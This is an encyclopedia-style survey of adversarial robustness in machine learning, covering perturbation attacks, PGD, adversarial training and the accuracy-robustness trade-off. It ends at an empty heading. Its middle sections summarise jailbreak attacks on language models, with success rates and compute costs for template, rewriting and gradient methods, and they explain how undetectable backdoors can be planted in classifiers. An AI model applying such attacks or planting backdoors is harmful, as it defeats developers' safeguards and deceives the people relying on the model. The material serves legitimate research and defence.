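# Adversarial robustness and the attackability of machine learning models

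## What makes a model robust, and what makes it attackable?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Such attacks predate modern AI. By 2004, spammers were getting past automatic filters by padding their messages with harmless words. The attacks drew far more attention from about 2014, after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that state-of-the-art image-recognition networks misread photographs after changes too small for a person to see. Researchers have since found the same kind of failure in malware detectors, voice assistants and language models, the systems behind chatbots.

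### Classifiers and threat models

Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" or "truck", or emails into "spam" or "not spam". A classifier's behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives wrong answers on labelled examples. A trained model is only useful if it also works on inputs outside the training set, and that ability has limits. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its series on AI safety concepts, a deep neural network that learned to recognise cats and dogs from black-and-white pictures will probably recognise them in colour, but it cannot recognise a fish if its training data included none. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly.

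An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong output or, for a language model, a forbidden one. Typically the model handled the original correctly, and a person sees little or no difference between the two versions.

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The threat model has to limit how much the attacker may change the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey, which no classifier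 could identify.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. People who run malware detectors, for example, worry almost entirely about malicious programs that pass as benign. The attacker may know the model's weights and gradients (a white-box attack) or may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs (a black-box attack). Researchers who work on images usually limit the attacker's changes with a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which is the most that any pixel value may change. If $\delta$ is the change to the image, the rule is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of $\delta$ in absolute value.

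Carlini and colleagues concede that this budget matches real threats badly. Someone who disguises malware can rewrite as much of the program as she likes, provided it still does its damage. Their defence of the budget is that it is precise, and that a model which fails under so tight a restriction will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. (The reverse does not hold.)

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under *every* permitted change. Even a small photograph has too many permitted changes to try them all, and there is usually no practical way to compute robust accuracy exactly. Researchers therefore attack the model and measure the share of inputs it still classifies correctly. Attacks can miss failures, so this share is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

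### Why many tiny changes add up

A simple linear classifier shows how an invisible change to an image can flip its label. Suppose the classifier computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and outputs "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The input $x$ is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it has 3,072 entries, each between 0 and 1. Each weight in $w$ is either 0.01 or −0.01, with some of each, and the score for one particular image is 0.6.

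An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Her best move within the budget is to push every entry by the full $\varepsilon$, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each entry then contributes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ and all the contributions pull the same way, so the score falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The label flips once that fall matches the original score. The smallest per-pixel change that suffices is therefore

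$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1} = \frac{0.6}{3{,}072 \times 0.01} \approx 0.0195.$$

On the usual scale of 0 to 255 this is about 5 levels, which few people would notice. (The formula ignores entries already at 0 or 1, which have no room to move in one direction.)

An attacker who could alter only one entry would have to move it by 60, but entries only range from 0 to 1. Random noise is also too weak, because the contributions mostly cancel. If every entry moves up or down by 0.0195 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.011, roughly 55 times too little. The attack works by coordinating thousands of small changes, and its effect grows with the number of inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. If the weights and score were the same size as before, which they need not be in a real classifier, changing each entry by a tenth of one level would be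 enough.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial vulnerability to linearity and tested this explanation on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% under the worst change allowed by a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ per pixel. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits easily because the images are nearly black and white. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Changing pixels by the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classified an image.

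Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but there are competing explanations. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, review a line of theory showing that for certain mathematically simple distributions in many dimensions, almost every input lies close to a misclassified one. That work does not settle whether photographs behave like those distributions. The linear arithmetic proves that linearity alone can cause near-invisible failures, but not that it is the only cause in deep networks.

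### Searching with gradients

No such formula gives the smallest change for a deep network, so the attacker has to search. Her guide is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which records for each pixel value how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. In the linear classifier the gradient has the same signs everywhere, and a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along them is the best attack possible. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same single step to deep networks and called it the fast gradient sign method. But there the gradient changes as the image moves, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack at the centre of the work by Mądry and colleagues, takes many short steps:

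1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then check whether the model's answer is wrong. If it is still right, start again from a new random point for as long as time allows.

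In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back (the "projection"),

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ for the correct label. The attack climbs the loss, in spite of its name; climbing the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

Results from one of their networks show how much the search matters. They had trained it to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and its clean accuracy was 87.3%. With an attack budget of 8 levels out of 255, the same network correctly classified 56.1% of test images under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

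Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the losses it reached clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated failures that gradients do not lead to.

The same attack can serve the defender. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns, and its aim fits in one line:

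$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the attack, which finds the permitted change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the loss under the worst change, averaged over the data, as low as possible. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. With the seven PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

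Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies the alternation if the inner search finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. If the loss were almost zero even at the true maximum, no permitted change would fool the model. With PGD, that assurance depends on how close the search comes to the true maximum.

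Defining robustness as the training goal also doesn't guarantee that training can achieve it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proves that, for some tasks, a robust classifier exists and a limited amount of data is enough in principle to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a broad class (statistical query algorithms) can do so.

### What a successful attack costs

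Robust accuracy counts an input as a failure if any permitted change makes the model misclassify it, however hard that change is to find. Attackability is how easily a given attacker can make the model fail, so it varies with the attacker even when the model doesn't change. The CIFAR-10 network above correctly classified 50.0% of its test images under seven steps of white-box PGD, and 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy of the network. The second test was a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a model they control, called a surrogate model, and uses them against a different target. The target had the same failures in both tests, but the attacker with less access found fewer of them.

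The natural way to measure a single input's attackability is by the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, which is the definition Raina and Gales (2023) use in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*. After looking at the spread of these sizes, they called samples below 0.05 attackable and samples above 0.39 robust, and left the rest unclassified. By these thresholds, the linear classifier's image with a score of 0.6 is attackable, an image with a score of 3 is unclassified (its smallest change is about 0.098), and only images with scores of about 12 or more are robust.

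Raina and Gales found that some images were attackable on all three of the networks they used to build their measure, so part of the weakness comes from the image. They also found that a small detector trained to identify attackable samples did so better than the model's confidence in its answer. Their measure is limited because, for deep networks, it relies on the smallest successful change that an attack found, and a better attack may find a smaller one.

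The typical attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak can use any wording, and pixel distances mean little for text, so researchers usually cap the number of attempts instead of the distance. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of forbidden requests for which the attack worked within the cap. If the cap is ten, a success on the tenth attempt counts as much as one on the first. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting each success by the number of extra steps it took. With the paper's settings, however, a success always counts for at least 0.8, so a slow attack that always works scores at least as well as an instant one that works on 80% of requests.

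*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots its results against the computation an attack takes. It borrows the idea of a work factor from computer security, where engineers rate a lock or a cipher by the effort needed to break it. The paper counts computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one elementary calculation. Running a language model once takes about $2NL$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) and $L$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 200 tokens, that is 3.2 trillion FLOPs (3.2 TFLOPs).

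Each of the three attacks ran for up to ten queries. One used ready-made templates, another had a second language model rewrite the request, and the third was a white-box search with gradients. Adding up the compute used at every step gives a curve of success rate against compute, which shows the average compute at which half of the forbidden requests have succeeded.

| Target model | Attack | Success within ten queries | Compute to reach 50% success (TFLOPs) |
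|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 base, 8B parameters | Templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 base, 8B parameters | Rewriting | 100% | 11.2 |
| Tulu 3 base, 8B parameters | Gradients | 100% | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B parameters | Gradients | 99% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B parameters | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B parameters | Gradients | 73% | 399.7 |

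On the Tulu base model (a language model before any safety training), the success rates are identical, but the resources required differ by a factor of more than six. In the Qwen rows, breaking the larger model takes twenty times the resources needed for the smaller one with gradients but less than three times with templates, so an attacker with a choice would use templates.

Part of the twenty-fold rise in attack compute comes from model size. The larger model has roughly fifteen times as many parameters, so each gradient step against it takes roughly fifteen times as much compute, even if the model is no harder to fool. An attacker still has to pay for that compute, but the added expense is weak evidence that the larger model handles adversarial inputs better.

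A single threshold can also hide differences between attacks that fall short of it. On a version of Tulu 3 with some further training, neither the rewriting attack nor the gradient attack reached 50% success within ten queries, so the compute needed to reach that threshold is formally infinite for both. Yet the rewriting attack gained seven times as much success per unit of compute as the gradient attack. For such cases, Ehghaghi and colleagues add a measure of average efficiency, which is roughly the success gained per FLOP. Neither measure includes the human labour of inventing a template, and none of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence. Real attackers may need more or fewer resources than these measures suggest.

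### Failures that exist and failures that someone finds

The model and the threat model alone determine whether any permitted change makes the model fail, but whether someone finds such a change also depends on their method, access and computing power. Mądry and colleagues moved from the first question to the second when they described the defender's goal as a model without adversarial examples, "or at least so that an adversary cannot find them easily". A failure can exist yet be very unlikely to be found by a given method. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas someone who searches deliberately may find it quickly.

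With a budget of 5 levels, the linear classifier has failures that are easy to find, since anyone who knows the weights can compute them from the formula. With a budget of 4 levels, the same image is safe, because its score starts at 0.6 and can fall by at most $\frac{4}{255} \times 30.72 \approx 0.48$. No attacker can find a failure within that budget, whatever her resources, because none exists. A proof of this kind is called a robustness certificate, and researchers have worked out certificates for some neural networks too. As Garg and colleagues observe, a certificate covers a stated distance around a stated input. A larger change, in this example just one more level, can still fool the model while the image looks the same to a person.

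Someone can also report a failure that doesn't exist. The crudest way is to exceed the budget, for example by using a 6-level change against a model whose developers claimed robustness only up to 4. Carlini and colleagues consider such results useful research but say they don't break the defence, because its developers never claimed robustness to changes that large.

Evaluations of language models more often go wrong in the scoring. Reading every output by hand is impractical, so researchers let another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of four automated judges with human labels for more than 6,000 answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Attacks that sample many answers and stop at the first one the judge flags create more chances for a false alarm, which is then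 counted as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. The near-chance result needs careful interpretation because people labelled only answers that a separate automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample was mostly missing the plain refusals that any judge gets right. A false alarm also doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the model may have real failures elsewhere.

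A model can also have failures that the searcher does not find. This happens by accident with gradient masking, where a property of the model makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how to produce such failures on purpose. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

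One version of the backdoor construction works on any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model and lacks the key cannot feasibly find any input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. If the original is perfectly robust, every input to the backdoored version still has an adversarial example, yet no efficient test of the model's answers can tell the two apart. For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an inspector with the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor.

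The same cryptography can also help the defender. Garg and colleagues build a classification task in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. Adversarial examples exist within the budget, and an attacker with unlimited time could find them by trying every possible signature. An attacker with realistic computing power cannot feasibly forge one, so the attack succeeds no more often than the classifier's ordinary error rate. In a variant where the classifier must always give an answer, the attacker with realistic computing power almost never succeeds, while the one with unlimited time succeeds about half the time. Both tasks are artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect a practical task such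 as recognising photographs.

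## Does making a classifier robust cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss on CIFAR-10 by training the same kind of network both normally and against PGD with increasing budgets. It also tested training on batches that were half altered and half unaltered images. The normally trained network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%. In each row below, training and attack used the same budget.

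| Budget (levels out of 255) | Ordinary training: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust | Half-and-half: clean | Half-and-half: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 89.6% | 69.9% | 90.1% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 86.5% | 57.8% | 88.3% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% | 84.7% | 37.6% |

At 8 levels, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points. Mixing in unaltered images recovered 5.2 of those points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

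The loss is not universal. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training against very small changes nudged clean accuracy up from 99.31% to 99.41%. Adversarial training also helped clean accuracy when there were few training images, because the altered copies worked as extra data. With the full training sets and larger budgets, the gain turned into a loss. (For language models the comparable cost is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.)

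The loss of accuracy could come from poor training methods, too little data, or the task itself, and it would be permanent only if it came from the task.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can avoid the conflict. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

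If $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre only 0.03 to the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts its centre three standard deviations from zero and makes its sign right 99.87% of the time. Averaging the weak features therefore gives higher clean accuracy than relying on the first feature.

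An attacker who can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ pushes each weak feature towards the wrong label, which moves its centre from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The average of the weak features is then right 0.13% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot turn the first feature from 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

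A cleverer combination of the features might seem to offer both, but a short argument rules it out. Call an unaltered input "consistent" if $x_1$ matches the label and "mixed" if it doesn't. (The weak features always lean towards the label.) Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on consistent inputs and $b$ its error rate on mixed ones. Its clean error is then

$$\delta = pa + (1-p)b.$$

The attack reverses the lean of the weak features. A consistent input with label +1 becomes an input with $x_1 = +1$ and weak features that lean towards −1. An unaltered mixed input with label −1 looks exactly the same. The classifier cannot tell them apart, so it gets the attacked input right only as often as it gets the mixed input wrong, which is with probability $b$. By the same reasoning, it gets an attacked mixed input right with probability $a$. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most $pb + (1-p)a$.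 For a fixed clean error, that expression is largest when all the errors fall on mixed inputs, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

Suppose the clean accuracy is 99%. The classifier errs on 1% of the data and mixed inputs make up 5%, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of the mixed inputs. It then withstands the attack on at most a fifth of the consistent inputs, which make up the other 95% of the data, so its robust accuracy is at most $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$. The cap is 38% at 98% clean accuracy, 76% at 96%, and 95% at 95%. Above 95%, each point of clean accuracy lowers this cap by 19 points.

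The result holds only if the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. If $p$ were 1, a classifier could use $x_1$ alone and score 100% on both measures. The attacker's budget must also be large enough to reverse the weak features. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ in the example, their centre only moves to 0.02, and averaging them still gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

The theorem's most important assumption is that nothing else in the input reveals the label. An attacked example of one class can be statistically identical to an unaltered example of the other, yet the task assigns them different labels, so no person or machine could reliably tell them apart. People can usually tell an attacked photograph of one class from an unaltered photograph of another. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their task implicitly assumes that no classifier is both robust and very accurate, so the theorem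 doesn't establish that this holds for photographs.

The bound applies to every classifier, however it was obtained, so it does not depend on the amount of training data. Training still determines which classifier results. For a standard type of linear classifier, minimising the ordinary loss provably gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss gives 95% on both.

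### Do real networks rely on such features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps predict the label but a permitted change to the input can reverse it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still cites their account, along with that of Tsipras and colleagues, as an explanation of the accuracy loss.

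The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" slightly altered each training image until an ordinary network classified it as another, randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, most of the new labels are wrong, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "truck". A new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance. A person can see nothing truck-like in the picture of the dog, so the useful information must have been in the small alteration.

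This is good evidence that non-robust features exist in photographs and that networks learn from them, but it doesn't show that a classifier needs them. If the robust features of a photograph were always enough to identify it, the real world would resemble the artificial task with $p = 1$, and a better training method could drop the non-robust features without reducing accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues ran a more direct test on pictures of 5s and 7s, with a linear classifier. They ranked the pixels by how strongly they correlate with the label, then trained classifiers in the ordinary way on the highest-ranked pixels, adding more each time. Clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell as they added weaker pixels. Ordinary training on only a few strong pixels gave better robustness than adversarial training on all the pixels. The trade-off therefore appears in real data, although a linear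 classifier of raw pixels has few other features to use.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that smaller changes fooled the more accurate networks. On the fitted curve, the per-pixel change needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is about a third of that for one with 60%. But the networks differed in design and were all undefended, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much accuracy a given network would lose if it were made robust.

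### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A classifier can fail on an input under attack in two ways: it may already misclassify the unaltered input, or it may classify the original correctly while some permitted change flips the answer. The first kind is natural error. The second is boundary error, because the input lies too close to the boundary between two classes. Every failure is one or the other, so

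$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each. As *SORA* (2026) sets it out, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network assigns to the classes, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second penalises the network when a permitted change to the image alters its output, whether or not the original output was correct. A larger $1/\lambda$ puts more weight on stability, and the recommended value for CIFAR-10 is 6.

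The public leaderboard RobustBench tests both TRADES and the older method of Mądry and colleagues with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The Mądry network has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy at 8 levels, while the TRADES network has 84.9% and 53.1%. TRADES therefore has 2.2 points more natural error and 11.3 points less boundary error.

A classifier could in principle have neither error, so the split doesn't prove that the two conflict. The second term contains no label $y$, so a trainer can compute it on unlabelled photographs.

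### Is the conflict built into photographs?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) makes the most direct argument that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. It measures the distances between images of different classes in standard datasets, and finds that even the closest pairs in CIFAR-10 differ by several times the usual 8-level budget. Suppose every pair of images from different classes is at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier gives any new image the class of its nearest neighbour among all images of the classes. An image altered by less than $r$ is still more than $r$ from every image of another class, so its original remains closer and its label cannot change. If $r$ is above the budget, this classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

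The nearest-neighbour rule requires every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a tiny sample of them. The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not how to learn one. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to training methods that produce networks that either are not smooth enough around each image or generalise poorly to new images.

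The distances between CIFAR-10 images were measured in a finite sample, and samples in many dimensions are nearly always far apart. A sample from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would also look well separated, although the conflict between accuracy and robustness is provable there. With the numbers used above, two random inputs from that task differ by less than 0.12 (twice the budget) on any single weak feature about 7% of the time, and the chance that they do so on all 10,000 at once is effectively zero. The separation of CIFAR-10 images is therefore compatible with there being no conflict, but it can't rule one out.

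*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) provides a different kind of geometric evidence. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network classified it as "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. Then they estimated how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one class vary in only 10 to 20. If the region that a network classifies as "cat" nearly fills the space of images, every photograph of a dog is close to some part of it.

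Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions, though even the most robust networks remained far from the figure for real photographs. On this account, a network could become more robust by no longer classifying noise as cats, which need not make it misclassify any photograph of a cat. However, the comparison across networks shows only a correlation, and the proof that fewer dimensions mean greater distances covers only a simplified model.

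Too little data is another possible cause. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form bell-shaped clouds in many dimensions. Learning a robust classifier for this task takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, and the ratio grows with the number of dimensions. Tsipras and colleagues point out that unlimited data would remove the trade-off from this task but not from their own. The two results are compatible because they concern different distributions, and a drop in clean accuracy seen with one fixed training set could have either cause.

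*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how a shortage of data can produce the drop in accuracy. It studies cases where a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists and every added training example has the correct label, yet accuracy still gets worse. The effect appears in a small example where the true rule is $y = x_1$ and a second input, $x_2$, is irrelevant but has a variance of 10, compared with 1 for $x_1$. The learner predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and picks the smallest weights that fit its data.

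1. Before the learner has any informative examples, both weights are 0, and the average squared error on new inputs is 1.
2. Someone adds one correct example, with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and $y = 1$. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½.
3. The error is now $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 10 = 2.75$, because the learner has given half the credit to an input that varies a lot and means nothing.

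With a few more varied examples the learner would find the true weights, 1 and 0, and the damage would vanish.

Unlabelled data can repair this loss of accuracy sooner. In robust self-training, the learner must still fit the added example, but it chooses the weights that do so while keeping predictions on unlabelled inputs closest to the original model's. Because $x_2$ varies more in the unlabelled inputs, shifting weight onto it would change many predictions. The resulting weights are 10/11 and 1/11, and the error drops to 0.09, below its original value. For noise-free linear regression with enough unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never does worse on unaltered inputs than ordinary training.

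The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues is correct for the task it describes, but all of this weakens the case for extending it to photographs. If data shortage causes much of the loss in practice, more data should raise clean and robust accuracy together, and on CIFAR-10 it has. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues added a large set of unlabelled photographs to a method based on TRADES. On RobustBench, their network scores 89.7% clean and 59.5% robust, which is 4.8 and 6.5 points higher than the original TRADES network, although it has fewer layers. An undefended network of the same design is still 5.1 points more accurate on clean images.

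### How large the gap is now

By 2024 researchers were training on synthetic photographs, and image generators could supply almost as many as they had the compute to use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic datasets that varied in size and quality, and fitted curves to predict how far scaling could raise robust accuracy. Its best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the record at the time.

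The curves also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the day's leading AI chips.

To find out why there should be a ceiling, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.5%. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had left no clear trace of the original object or had turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. Without these, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three raters, all from the research team, are too few to establish that human accuracy is about 90%. But the invalid images reveal a flaw in the benchmark, which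 at 8 levels sometimes counts a network's answer as wrong when people would give the same answer.

The next record came from MeanSparse, a method that takes an adversarially trained network and damps small variations in its internal signals. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists it at the top of RobustBench for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table splits the errors of the CIFAR-10 entries as Zhang and colleagues proposed. AutoAttack can miss failures, so the true boundary errors may be higher.

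| CIFAR-10 network, 8-level budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | 12.9% | 43.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% | 15.1% | 31.8% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.7% | 59.5% | 10.3% | 30.2% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | 8.9% | 25.2% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
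| MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 6.4% | 18.3% |

For years after TRADES, natural and boundary error fell together, so most of the clean accuracy that early adversarial training lost on CIFAR-10 was recoverable. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed tradeoff between accuracy and robustness like the one in the artificial task.

How much accuracy is still lost depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. Bunzel's main complaint is that papers on robustness seldom report how well an undefended model would do. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model he lists reaches 99.5%, about 6 points above the MeanSparse network, but it has a different design. Undefended networks of the same family, WideResNets, score 95% to 96% in his tables, which is only around 2 points higher than MeanSparse. This second comparison probably understates the loss, because the robust network was also trained on hundreds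 of millions of synthetic images. A fair test would train the undefended network on the same data.

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels, the best MeanSparse network reaches 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Its natural error of 21.2% is now larger than its boundary error of 16.7%, so ordinary mistakes account for most of its failures under attack. The best undefended model reaches 91.0% clean accuracy. Bunzel finds that the 30 robust ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 points compared with undefended models of matching design.

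His figures for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, need more caution. He puts the most robust network, at 75.1% clean and 44.8% robust accuracy, about 20 points below its undefended counterpart. But he calculates that gap from 95.34%, the score he uses for the same counterpart on the much easier CIFAR-10. The loss is under 6 points when measured against another undefended WideResNet in his CIFAR-100 data, which scores 80.75%. Only ten models have an exact match, and their average loss is 14 points.

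RobustBench had no entry newer than 2024 when Bunzel compiled his figures in July 2026, so more recent results come from the papers' own tests. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes the loss of clean accuracy as a persistent flaw of adversarial training, but aims to raise clean and robust accuracy together, citing theoretical work that casts doubt on a conflict between them. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of budgets, with extra weight on unaltered images. Its larger network scored 94.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, and its robust accuracy was 82.6% at 2 levels, 69.4% at 4 and 48.3% at 8. Its clean accuracy is within a point of the undefended network of the same design on RobustBench, but its robust accuracy at 8 levels is 27 points below that of the MeanSparse network.

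The paper also doubled the weight on unaltered images. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both of the networks tested. Robust accuracy at 8 levels fell by 1.6 points in the larger network but rose by 1.4 in the smaller one, so even here the trade-off wasn't consistent.

None of these tests covers attacks outside the per-pixel budget.

### Which classes bear the loss

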